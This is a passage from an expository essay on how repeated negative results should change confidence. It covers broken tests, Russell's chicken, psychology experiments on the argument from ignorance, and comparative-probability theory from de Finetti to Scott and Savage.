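If the test itself may be broken, another empty net can make someone less confident that the fish is absent, which never happened in the examples so far. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses cases in which a test has a small chance of a hidden failure that makes it give the same result whatever the truth is.

Suppose a laboratory tests a water sample repeatedly for a contaminant. Before any test, the contaminant is as likely to be absent as present. There is a 1% chance that the test is stuck on negative, regardless of the sample. Otherwise it detects a present contaminant 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none, independently on each trial. After n negatives, the odds of "absent" against "present" are

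(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) to (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ).

| Negatives so far | Credence that the contaminant is absent | Credence that the test is stuck | Credence that the next trial will be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.892 | 0.020 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.027 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.055 | 0.905 |
| 20 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.914 |
| 50 | 0.602 | 0.797 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

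The first three negatives almost eliminate the possibility that the test works and the contaminant is present. The main remaining possibilities are a working test on clean water, which gives a negative nine times in ten, and a stuck test, which always gives one. Each further negative multiplies the odds of a stuck test by about 1.11. A stuck test gives no information about the water, so as a stuck test becomes more likely, the credence in "absent" falls back toward its starting value.

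The proofs about exchangeable trials still hold here. The rate of positive results is 0 if the test is stuck, 0.1 if it works and the water is clean, and 0.9 if it works and the water is contaminated. As the proofs require, the credence that the rate is at most 0.1 rises with every negative, from 0.505 before any trials to 0.999 after three, and the credence in "next" rises all the way down the table. But "absent" does not correspond to a group of low rates, because it covers all of the cases with a rate of 0.1 and only half of those with a rate of 0. The rate depends on both the test and the water, so it is no longer a reliable guide to the contaminant once a stuck test becomes a serious possibility. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine are associated with the general point that an experiment tests its main hypothesis together with assumptions about the apparatus.

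One positive result can therefore be reassuring, because it proves that the test is not stuck. Three negatives and one positive give odds of 81 to 1 for "absent", a credence of 0.988, which is higher than an all-negative run of any length can reach. Over fifty trials on clean water, a working test should give about five false alarms, so a run with none looks suspicious.

The reversal depends on those false alarms. If a working test never gave a positive on clean water, the credence in "absent" would rise to 0.990 and stay there. Gunn and colleagues describe a real case of such a ceiling in cryptographic software, which often checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test. The test always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so a composite should pass 64 rounds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But if the program sits for a month in memory without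 error correction, they estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that a stray fault has flipped a bit and made it accept every number. More rounds cannot reduce the error below that figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended bound.

The paper's main example is a police line-up. Based on experimental data, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether guilty or innocent. If the prior odds of guilt are even and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the credence in guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the credence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

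Gunn and colleagues connect this with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom all its judges condemned. In their model, the rule would have reduced false convictions, although they concede that judges who confer are not independent. The Talmud's reason was instead that sentencing had to wait until the next day in case new points for the defence turned up.

How far confidence falls depends on how the tests fail. If stuck tests were more common on clean water, so that 80% of them occurred there, the credence in "absent" would settle at 0.8. If a faulty test could still weakly distinguish clean water from contaminated, the credence would fall and then rise again towards 1 once enough results had accumulated. So a long unanimous run is not always worthless.

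### Days that are not alike

In Bertrand Russell's chapter *On Induction* (1912), a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Each day can be counted as a trial, with a positive result if the man kills the chicken. If the chicken treats the days as exchangeable, its confidence in surviving the next day never falls and is highest on the evening before the man kills it.

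A neighbour with the same record could draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose the neighbour knows that the man kills each chicken on some day from the 81st to the 100th, with each day equally likely. After 80 safe days, the neighbour gives the bird a 1 in 20 chance of dying the next day. The chance rises to 1 in 10 after 90 safe days, and death is certain after 99. The order of the days matters to the neighbour because day 5 and day 95 are different kinds of trial.

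Russell used the story to separate the fact that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same from the question of whether there is a good reason for the expectation. He also insisted that probability is relative to data. Someone who has seen only white swans may be right, on that evidence, to think it probable that all swans are white. Learning that colour varies a great deal within species gives them new data but does not show that their earlier estimate was wrong. Likewise, the chicken may have judged its own evidence correctly. It lacked the neighbour's knowledge of what happened to other chickens, which it could not have gained from more mornings of its own.

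Confidence that the next trial will succeed can also rise with each failure when the trials are alike but limited in number, as with the urn containing one white ball. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) considers a search for a letter that is in a desk with probability 0.8, and equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary, permanently locked drawers, which hold the letter whenever it is not in the desk. All ten drawers are then equally likely to hold it. After n drawers have been found empty, 10 − n remain, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is 1/(10 − n), which rises with n, while the chance that it is still somewhere in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls.

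Before the search, the searcher's credence is 0.9 that the next drawer will be empty and 0.2 that all the drawers will be empty. After four empty drawers these become 0.83 and 0.33, and after seven, with one drawer left, both are 0.67. The same negative results can reasonably make the searcher less hopeful of finding the letter but more hopeful about the next drawer, because the letter, unlike the white ball, may be missing.

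With earthquakes, it can be hard to tell which way the ranking should go. Each quiet day on a fault is a negative trial. A long quiet spell suggests that the next earthquake is near if strain builds up until the fault slips, but that the lull may last if earthquakes come in clusters. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, show that the answer for long spells depends on whether very long intervals between earthquakes become rare faster or slower than under an exponential distribution.

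- If long intervals become rare faster than that, a longer quiet spell shortens the expected remaining wait. With perfectly regular earthquakes, the wait shrinks by a day every day.
- If they become rare more slowly, a longer quiet spell lengthens the expected wait.
- In the exponential case itself, the quiet spell makes no difference to someone who knows the average interval. Someone who has to estimate the average from past intervals and the present spell will raise the estimate as the spell goes on, which restores the usual ranking.

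*Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake* describes worldwide data in which the expected wait for one class of earthquake is about 2 months just after the last one, 2.2 months after two quiet months, and 2.4 months after a quiet year. Sornette and Knopoff warn against extrapolating such patterns, since nobody can know the distribution of intervals longer than any yet observed, which is the distribution that applies in an unprecedented quiet spell.

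### Assumptions behind the simple ranking

Of the claims in the running example, "never" needs the fewest assumptions. It entails that each trial will be negative, so a negative result cannot lower its credence, whether or not the trials are exchangeable. Even the neighbour's credence that the man will never kill the chicken does not fall, because it stays at zero. In the water example, if the testing could go on forever, "never" is equivalent to the claim that the test is stuck, and its credence rises from 0.01 towards 1 while confidence that the water is clean declines.

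For claims about the next trial or the next m trials, the earlier proofs show that exchangeability in an endless series is sufficient for the ranking to hold, but the clustered earthquakes show that it isn't necessary. The claim that the rate is below some cutoff assumes that one rate governs all the trials, and the neighbour would deny that this is true of the chicken's days.

People usually care whether the fish, infection or contaminant is present, and for that question the ranking needs a further assumption. Given the results so far, and allowing for a broken test, each new negative must be at least as likely if the thing is absent as if it is present. In the water example, this is true for the first three trials. After three negatives, the credence in another is 0.901 if the contaminant is absent and 0.919 if it is present, because if a contaminant is present and has been missed three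 times, the test is most likely stuck.

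## How people rank negative evidence

Psychologists have tested how people judge negative results by studying the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to reject it, or a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to accept it. Textbooks have long called this a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Yet scientists routinely argue that a drug is not toxic because nobody has observed a toxic effect. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed that the textbook examples are legitimate but weak inductive arguments.

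### One study or fifty

Oaksford and Hahn tested this with written dialogues on two topics, in which one character tries to convince another. They varied three things:

- whether the argument was positive ("the drug is toxic because a toxic effect was observed") or negative ("the drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed");
- whether it rested on one study or on 50;
- how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion.

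*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports that participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and 50 studies more convincing than one. The listener's prior belief also made a difference. So people rank a long all-negative run above a short one, as every exchangeable prior does. But the experiment compared only two lengths, and the paper acknowledges that a contrast between one study and 50 is hard to ignore.

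Positive arguments can be stronger than negative ones because of the error rates of the tests behind them. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a test flags 70% of toxic drugs and clears 90% of harmless ones. A positive result then raises the credence in "toxic" to 0.875, while a negative result raises the credence in "not toxic" only to 0.75. At even prior odds, positive results are stronger whenever the test is better at clearing harmless drugs than at catching toxic ones and the two percentages add up to more than 100. Hahn and colleagues note that many clinical and psychological tests are like this. A fishing net is too, since catching a fish proves there are fish in the water, but an empty net doesn't prove there are none.

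In their own first experiment, they varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of studies. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The table gives the average ratings.

| What varied | Stronger version | Weaker version |
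|---|---|---|
| Source (for transport, a research body or passers-by on television) | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Form (positive or negative) | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Listener's prior belief ("fairly convinced" or "sort of believed") | 4.47 | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the last two were small. The materials are also quite different from a series of trials that all came out negative. In the negative version of the transport dialogue, the speaker argues that privatisation is not beneficial, which is closer to stating a conclusion than to reporting a search that found nothing.

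In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) fitted a Bayesian model to these ratings. Such a fit shows that some set of probabilities would produce roughly the observed pattern. A harder test is whether the factors combine as Bayes' theorem predicts. Suppose each study would detect a toxic drug half the time and never gives a false alarm. After one clean study, a listener whose credence that the drug is not toxic began at 0.3 should reach 0.46, and one who began at 0.7 should reach 0.82. After 50 clean studies both should be almost certain, so prior belief should matter much less. Hahn and colleagues mention that Bayes' theorem predicts many such interactions, but they analyse only the separate effects.

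### Whether silence is informative

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If somebody looks and finds none, that is evidence that no bear has visited recently. If nobody looks, or a friend covers up any tracks first, seeing none is equally likely whether or not a bear has visited, so it should not change anyone's mind.

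Hahn and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people respond to how complete a search or record is. Seventy-two undergraduates judged inferences from a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. A timetable is nearly complete, so if it does not list a station, the train almost certainly does not stop there. A newspaper archive that does not mention a secret treaty is much weaker evidence that no treaty exists. Ratings differed strongly between the four records, as did the relative strength of positive and negative evidence.

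Some of the inferences had the same form as the one about ghosts, in which a lack of evidence against something supports its existence. These averaged 3.36 out of 10, which was significantly above zero. That is a low bar, because a single rating above zero makes the average positive. The ratings of two library inferences are more informative. Participants gave 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not say it is missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that it is not on the shelf because the catalogue does not say it is there. The ghost argument's weakness therefore does not come from its form. Hahn and colleagues attribute it to low prior belief in ghosts and the poor ability of any test to detect them.

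In *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), the missing evidence is something a person could have said but didn't. Ninety-five undergraduates read a fictional application from James, who wanted to study mathematics, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference and gave a second rating.

- When James's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings fell.
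- When a personal tutor who met him once a term wrote the same thing, ratings did not change reliably.
- When the teacher had first praised his mathematics, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

A maths teacher who thought James was good at maths would probably have mentioned it, while the tutor might not know. Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to praise his maths, criticise it or not mention it, first supposing that he was good at maths and then supposing that he was not. Of the 62 people who gave usable estimates after reading only the weak reference, 58 gave estimates that implied the referee's silence should count against James. None of the other four lowered their rating.

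This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The 58 must include at least 26 people who read the tutor's letter, and ratings in that group barely moved. The estimates therefore have to predict the size of a change in confidence as well as its direction. Harris and colleagues calculated ratings from the estimates without adjusting any parameters to improve the match. Across individuals, the calculated ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. Harris and colleagues also caution that being a good mathematician is not quite the same as deserving a place.

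Silence can also support a claim, depending on who is silent. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 British adults to read eight dialogues in which a politician ignores a question about the government's tax reforms. If the question is whether the reforms made the nation richer, a government politician would like to say yes, so silence suggests the answer is no. If the question is whether they worsened the nation's debt, silence suggests that they did. Participants drew both inferences, and drew them more strongly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than on the street.

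Another 49 people estimated the politicians' bias, expertise and need to be accurate. Young and colleagues put these estimates into a model in which a politician stays silent when the truth is unwelcome and lying is risky. The model's predictions explained 98% of the variance in the eight average ratings.

### Letters missing from a card

These experiments make the missing evidence conspicuous. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues mixed it with evidence that was present. They gave 126 students in Milan 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table showed how many cards in each deck carried each of four or five letters. The experimenter drew a card from one deck, chosen at random, and participants learned which letters were on the card and which were missing. They had to say which deck it probably came from, or that the two were equally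 likely. One problem had these numbers:

| Letter | Cards with it in deck 1 | Cards with it in deck 2 | On the drawn card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 50 | yes |
| C | 16 | 70 | yes |
| D | 10 | 94 | no |
| F | 10 | 96 | no |

The two letters on the card favour deck 2 by about 109 to 1, but the two missing letters favour deck 1 by about 338 to 1. Together they favour deck 1 by about 3 to 1, so deck 1 is the right answer. In every problem, the present and missing letters pointed to different decks, and across the problems they carried almost equal amounts of information. The next table shows what participants chose. The ranges cover problems with different proportions of present and missing letters.

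| Correct answer | Chose the deck favoured by the present letters | Chose the deck favoured by the missing letters | Chose "equally likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck favoured by the present letters | 62–69% | 19–22% | 11–17% |
| Deck favoured by the missing letters | 54–60% | 26–29% | 13–20% |
| Equally likely | 30–49% | 25–37% | 25–33% |

When the missing letters pointed to the right deck, fewer than three in ten answers were correct, which is worse than guessing among three options. Showing one group how many cards lacked each letter, instead of how many carried it, made little difference, and neither did showing another group both numbers. People were also more confident in choices that agreed with the present letters.

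Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues found the same neglect when the two decks were not equally likely at the start. In *Integration of base rates and new information in an abstract hypothesis-testing task* (2013), they told 40 students in one experiment and 48 in another that the experimenter had chosen the deck by drawing a ticket from an urn of 20, up to 19 of which were for one deck. The students' choices followed the prior probabilities and the strength of the present letters. Using the combined strength of all the letters did not improve predictions of those choices.

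Doctors may be less prone to undervalue negative evidence. Cherubini and colleagues discuss a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, who found no significant tendency for doctors to undervalue absent symptoms when diagnosing patients. The two researchers were cautious about this result because the absence of one symptom may go with the presence of another that the doctors did notice.

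The neglect of missing features complicates the result about positive and negative arguments. Participants rated negative arguments slightly lower, at an average of 4.27 against 4.53 for positive ones. They may have been allowing for tests that miss things, as the Bayesian account assumes, or they may have given less weight to things that did not happen. The ratings fit both explanations, and Hahn and colleagues did not ask participants how good they thought the tests were at detecting things. The card problems are more informative because they give the probabilities.

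The card problems do not show that people ignore negative results altogether. People clearly responded to the difference between one clean study and 50, and an all-negative run has no positive results to distract from the negative ones. Neglect of negative results is more likely to matter when results are mixed. If a net brings up an old photograph of the strange fish, people may give the photograph too much weight against 100 nets without the fish.

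### What a rating can establish

Even the claim that people order evidence sensibly assumes something about the rating scale. If two people rate an argument 0 and 9, and two others rate a second argument 4 and 4, the first argument has the higher average (4.5 against 4). Replacing each rating with its square root keeps every individual ranking but reverses the order of the averages, which become 1.5 and 2. If the ratings only show order, like the Mohs numbers for hardness, a small difference between averages may not mean much. The gap of more than two points between reliable and unreliable sources is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than the gap of 0.26 between positive and negative arguments.

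*Rational argument, rational inference* describes three increasingly demanding tests of whether people reason like Bayesians. The first checks whether judgments move in the direction probability theory requires. The second fits a model with adjustable probabilities to the judgments. The third fixes the predictions in advance, using either participants' own probability estimates or an experiment in which the probabilities are known. Harris and Hahn ran a test of the third kind in 2009, using maps on which witnesses had marked where a body might be, and a Bayesian model predicted 91% of the variance in participants' judgments. The paper argues that the first kind of test is well suited to checking whether ordinary intuitions agree with the theory, and is not just a poor substitute for the others.

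Whether a model adds or multiplies can also depend on the scale. Rusconi and colleagues concluded that people add the prior to the new evidence, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies them. But they measured the evidence by the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and Bayes' theorem also adds on a logarithmic scale. The choices between decks are therefore weak evidence that people add where Bayes' theorem would multiply. The second experiment also asked for a percentage between 51 and 100. Those answers are better evidence for simple addition, because a Bayesian's percentages would flatten out as they approached 100.

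In many of the experiments, participants judged how convinced the listener in a dialogue should be. This measures their view of the evidence, which may differ from their own confidence.

The gap between the 98% that Young and colleagues explained and the 18% in the experiment about James comes partly from averaging, which cancels out differences between individuals. Averaging can also produce a precise credence that nobody holds. If 84 people in a hundred answer 50 because they are unsure, and the other 16 answer 0 because they are certain the claim is false, the average is 42, and a model that predicts 42 fits the group perfectly.

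## Turning a ranking of beliefs into probabilities

When claims are ranked in a single chain, any probabilities that increase along the chain fit the ranking. If someone is more confident that the rate is below one in a hundred after 100 negatives than after 10, and more confident still after 1,000, then credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 fit, and so do 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53.

Probabilities have to do more than increase, because the credences of incompatible claims must add up. A ranking therefore starts to restrict the numbers once it covers combinations of claims. Suppose that after 100 negatives a person considers "never" and two ways in which it could turn out false:

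- "soon": the first positive result will come within the next 1,000 trials;
- "late": the first positive result will come after that.

The person is most confident in "never" and least confident in "late". Credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in "never", "soon" and "late" fit this ranking, and so do 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. If the person is also more confident in "soon or late" than in "never", the credence in "never" must be below one half, which rules out the second set.

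### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti proposed rules that any reasonable ranking of this kind should obey. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists five:

- A certainty ranks above an impossibility.
- No claim ranks below an impossibility.
- The ranking is transitive. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- The ranking is complete, so the person has a view on any two claims, even if the view is that they are equally likely.
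- The ranking is additive. If a claim is incompatible with both A and B, joining it by "or" to each of them leaves their order unchanged.

Additivity requires that someone more confident in "never" than in "soon" also be more confident in "never or late" than in "soon or late". Probabilities always satisfy this rule, since adding the same number to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is larger.

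The axioms imply that a person should be at least as confident in a claim as in anything that entails it. For example, "the next 50 trials will be negative" is true if either "never" is true or the first positive result comes after those 50 trials. The second possibility ranks at least as high as an impossibility. Adding "never" as an alternative to both preserves that order, so "the next 50 trials will be negative" ranks at least as high as "never".

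De Finetti conjectured in 1949 that for a finite collection of claims, these axioms guarantee that some probabilities fit the ranking. According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), de Finetti was answering his friend George Pólya, who thought that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. If the conjecture had been true, anyone who accepted a few plain rules about "at least as likely" would have had to rank claims in a way that numbers could represent. The conjecture is true for claims built from up to four basic outcomes (mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case), according to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), but it fails with five.

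### A ranking that no probabilities fit

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found the counterexample in 1959. To put it in terms of the strange fish, suppose an angler is sure that the fish lives in exactly one of five lakes, a, b, c, d and e. The angler ranks all 32 claims about which group of lakes contains it, and four of the comparisons are these:

| The angler is less confident that the fish is in | than that it is in |
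|---|---|
| a or c | d |
| a or d | b or c |
| c or d | a or e |
| b or e | a, c or d |

Lakes a, c and d each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and lakes b and e appear once on each side. So the two columns have the same total whatever probabilities we give the five lakes. No probabilities can fit the ranking, because the right-hand side would have to be larger in every row, and then the right-hand total would be larger too.

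A ranking with these four comparisons can obey all five axioms. One way to build such a ranking is to give lakes a to e the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 and rank every group of lakes by its total weight. Any ranking by weights obeys the axioms, and this one makes the two sides of each row equal, at 6, 7, 11 and 12. The angler then breaks these four ties in favour of the right-hand side. Five other pairs of groups have equal weights, and each comes from adding the same lake or lakes to both sides of one row. The angler breaks each of these ties in the same direction as its row, which keeps the ranking additive. The ranking also stays transitive because no three groups have the same weight.

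The weights never reverse the angler's ranking of two claims, but they make the claims in nine pairs equally probable where the angler ranks one above the other. Konek calls such a ranking almost representable. No adjustment to the weights can fix all nine ties, because any change that gets the first three rows right makes "b or e" more probable than "a, c or d", which gets the fourth row wrong.

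Snow shows the inconsistency by comparing margins, meaning how far one claim is ahead of another:

1. "a or e" ranks above "c or d", so the margin of a over an impossibility is larger than the margin of "c or d" over e.
2. "a, c or d" ranks above "b or e", so the margin of "c or d" over e is larger than the margin of b over a.
3. "b or c" ranks above "a or d", so the margin of b over a is larger than the margin of d over c.
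4. d ranks above "a or c", so the margin of d over c is larger than the margin of a over an impossibility.

The margin of *a* over an impossibility would then have to be larger than itself. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) contains a general result of this kind. The paper extends a ranking so that the same claims can be added to both sides of any comparison, even if they overlap with claims already there. A ranking that obeys de Finetti's axioms fits some probabilities exactly when the extended ranking contains no cycles.

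### Scott's condition

The logician Dana Scott gave the best-known repair in 1964. His condition applies to two equally long lists of claims that will contain the same number of true claims however things turn out. If each claim on one list is paired with a claim on the other, nobody may be at least as confident in every claim on one list as in its partner, and strictly more confident in at least one. The angler breaks this condition. If the fish is in lake a, c or d, two claims on each side of the table are true, and if it is in b or e, one on each side is true.

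Scott proved that a complete ranking of finitely many claims fits some probabilities if and only if it obeys this condition, ranks a certainty above an impossibility, and ranks nothing below an impossibility. Transitivity and additivity follow, so they don't need to be separate requirements.

The proof uses only ordinary facts about inequalities. It treats the probabilities of the basic outcomes as unknowns, so each comparison in the ranking becomes an inequality between two sums of unknowns. The first row of the table, for example, becomes a + c < d. If the system of inequalities has no solution, then some of them, some possibly used more than once, add up to 0 < 0. For the unknowns to cancel, each must appear equally often on both sides, so these inequalities form a pair of lists that breaks Scott's condition. If no such lists exist, the system has a solution, and dividing each value in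 it by their total gives probabilities.

Scott offered no reason why a rational person should care about counting truths in this way. Snow supplies one by supposing that the angler can choose one claim from each row and receives a dollar for each true one. The angler picks the right-hand claims, expecting to do better than with the left-hand ones, but both sets pay the same amount wherever the fish is. Snow grants that the angler has broken no rule of rational belief as such, and has only done badly at picking as many true claims as possible. So the argument should persuade people who want their ranking to be good for that task.

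Scott's condition is also harder to grasp than de Finetti's axioms, because it covers lists of every length. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite set of axioms about such comparisons can replace it, given only the basic rules of logic. The paper also describes a way around this that goes back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. De Finetti's additivity is enough if people may always split a claim into two equally likely halves using a new claim, such as the result of a coin toss.

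Suppose the angler tosses a fair coin twice and assigns one of the four equally likely results to each row of the table. One claim is that the fish is in one of the lakes on the right-hand side of the row the coin selects, and another is the same claim for the left-hand side. The coin has no bearing on the fish, so the angler still ranks the right-hand side higher within each row, and additivity makes the right-hand claim more likely overall. But lake a is on the right in two rows and on the left in two rows, so it contributes equally to both claims, and the other lakes balance in the same way. The angler should therefore also find the two claims equally likely. The angler's ranking satisfies the axioms for the lakes alone, but adding the coin leads to a contradiction.

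### Which probabilities?

Scott's condition guarantees that some probabilities fit a ranking, but usually many do. If someone judges only that "never" is likelier than its denial, credences in "never" of 0.51 and 0.99 both fit. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) points out that a whole class of probabilities fits when such a ranking is finite and has no ties. This is because strict inequalities still hold after small enough changes in the numbers.

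Ties in a ranking can fix the probabilities exactly. Suppose that after 100 negative trials a person divides the future into three periods and thinks the first positive result is equally likely to come in each. If "never" is as likely as all three periods together, its credence must be 1/2, and each period gets 1/6. If "never" is as likely as any two of the periods together, its credence must be 2/5, and each period gets 1/5. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* uses these two patterns to illustrate how splitting claims into equally likely parts can determine probabilities. But people's beliefs rarely contain such ties.

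The standard solution is to introduce something that can be divided into as many equally probable parts as we like. Koopman (1940), in *The Bases of Probability*, calls a set of n equally probable, mutually exclusive propositions an n-scale, and assumes that we can conceive of one for every n. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested using a coin tossed many times. Seven tosses of a fair coin give 128 equally likely sequences of heads and tails, and ten give 1,024.

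We can now measure a person's confidence that the next trial will be positive after 100 negatives. Suppose the person finds a positive result more likely than seven heads in a row, which has probability 1/128, and less likely than six heads in a row, which has probability 1/64. The credence must then be between 0.0078 and 0.0156. To narrow this down, we use more tosses and ask how many of the possible sequences the person can group together before the group becomes more likely than a positive result. Here is one possible set of answers:

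| Tosses | Possible sequences | Largest group no more likely than a positive result | Credence must be from | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0107 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 160 | 0.00977 | 0.00983 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,280 | 0.009804 | 0.009805 |

The credence is the number that the group's share of all the sequences converges to. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, compares this to measuring the area of a shape by drawing it on finer and finer grid paper and counting squares.

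### What the coin requires

The method works only if the person's ranking meets several conditions:

- The person treats all sequences of the same length as equally likely.
- The person can compare a positive result with any group of sequences, however long the sequences are.
- The comparisons obey de Finetti's axioms, including for mixed claims such as "the next trial will be positive or the first seven tosses will be heads".
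- There is no limit to how many tosses the person can consider.

Savage's own axiom requires that if a person finds A more likely than B, they can divide all the possibilities into finitely many parts, not necessarily equally likely, that are so small that A would still be more likely than B joined with any one of them. A coin tossed often enough provides such parts, and Savage noted that the person need not think it fair. Together with de Finetti's axioms, this guarantees that exactly one set of probabilities fits the ranking. A further axiom is needed to make the probabilities add up over infinitely many claims at once, which matters for endless runs.

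Savage's axiom can't hold if there are only finitely many basic outcomes, because some possible claim would then be the least likely, and nothing could be divided into parts less likely than that. Neth thinks rationality doesn't require anyone to divide possibilities so finely, and treats the axiom as describing a ranking rich enough to be measured. In *The Measurement of Belief* (1974), Suppes had similarly objected that some axioms of the standard theories cannot count as axioms of pure rationality.

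Nobody could give the answers in the last row of the table, which require judging that a positive result is at least as likely as getting one of 10,280 particular sequences of twenty tosses, but less likely than getting one of 10,281. Statisticians sometimes reply that physical measurement involves the same idealisation. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, compare the standard events to units such as the kilogram and the centimetre. A ruler has limited accuracy, but we still describe an object's length by a real number. The comparison is reasonable for the scale itself, but it gives less support to the assumption that a person has a precise degree of belief to measure. Someone who hesitates between 10 and 11 sequences out of 1,024 may have no view about which is the better match.

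Koopman's theory doesn't require a complete ranking. It gives each claim a lower and an upper probability by comparing the claim with sequences of coin tosses. The lower probability is the largest share of sequences that the person finds no more likely than the claim, and the upper probability is the smallest share that the person finds no less likely, each taken in the limit as the number of tosses grows. Suppose the person judges a positive result more likely than seven heads in a row and less likely than six, and has no view about anything in between. The lower probability is then 1/128 and the upper probability is 1/64. Koopman calls a claim "appraisable" when the two are equal, and gives only appraisable claims a numerical probability.

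Koopman also limited the theory to what he called experimental propositions, which a single decisive experiment could in principle verify. He counted a finite set of experiments as a single experiment, so the theory covers the claim that the next 50 trials will be negative. If the trials go on forever, it doesn't cover the claim that every trial will be negative, because no finite set of trials could verify that. Koopman described the restriction as a practical strategy that avoided serious logical difficulties.

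De Finetti had used equally likely auxiliary events in earlier work, and knew in 1949 that they would rescue his conjecture if it failed. Snow suggests that he left them out because he wanted a foundation that relied only on a person's own judgments, without gambling devices. Most people already agree on the probabilities of a fair coin's outcomes, so the probabilities for the fish come partly from those for the coin. The coin works like a metre bar, which does not create a table's length but is needed to express it in metres.

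### Comparing confidence after different runs

Comparing confidence after 1,000 negatives with confidence after 10 requires conditional comparisons, like those Mayo-Wilson and Saraf use. Koopman treated such comparisons as basic. Researchers have since found conditions like Scott's for them, and Konek credits Zoltan Domotor with the first such conditions for finite collections of claims, in 1969.

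Ibeling and colleagues show that conditional comparisons carry more numerical information than unconditional ones because they involve multiplication as well as addition. Suppose a person thinks it exactly as likely as not that the next two trials will both be negative, and that if the first were negative, they would be exactly as confident in the second as they now are in the first. Their credence in a single negative result, multiplied by itself, must then be one half, so the credence is 1/√2, or about 0.707. This number is irrational, and the person reached it without using a coin. Unconditional comparisons can never force a credence to be irrational.

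Even conditional comparisons may not settle the numbers. For example, two people could have these credences:

| Claim | One person | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| "late" | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| "soon" | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| "never" | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The numbers come from Ibeling and colleagues. The two people agree on every comparison, conditional or not, that can be made from these three claims. They would differ if four coin tosses were added, because a group of 11 of the 16 possible sequences has probability 0.6875, which is above the first person's credence in "never" and below the other's.

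### Getting by with weaker assumptions

Recent work has mainly tried to weaken the assumptions that older theorems made about people. Savage inferred comparative confidence from choices. A person who would rather win a prize if A is true than win the same prize if B is true is more confident in A. But Savage's theorem also assumed that people always maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and real people do not. Neth cites a 1998 study by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, who offered people a choice between two lotteries:

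- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96;
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

Most people chose the second lottery, although the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount. It would be strange to conclude that they have no degrees of belief. Neth's theorem requires sensible choices only between simple bets that pay a good prize if some claim is true and a worse one otherwise. If those choices meet five conditions, the ranking they reveal obeys de Finetti's axioms, and adding Savage's condition about small parts gives a unique set of probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover someone who prefers a risky prize to the same prize for certain because they enjoy gambling, since that preference breaks one of the conditions. It also doesn't cover a monk who doesn't care about any prize, because nobody can discover the monk's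 beliefs, if there are any, from bets.

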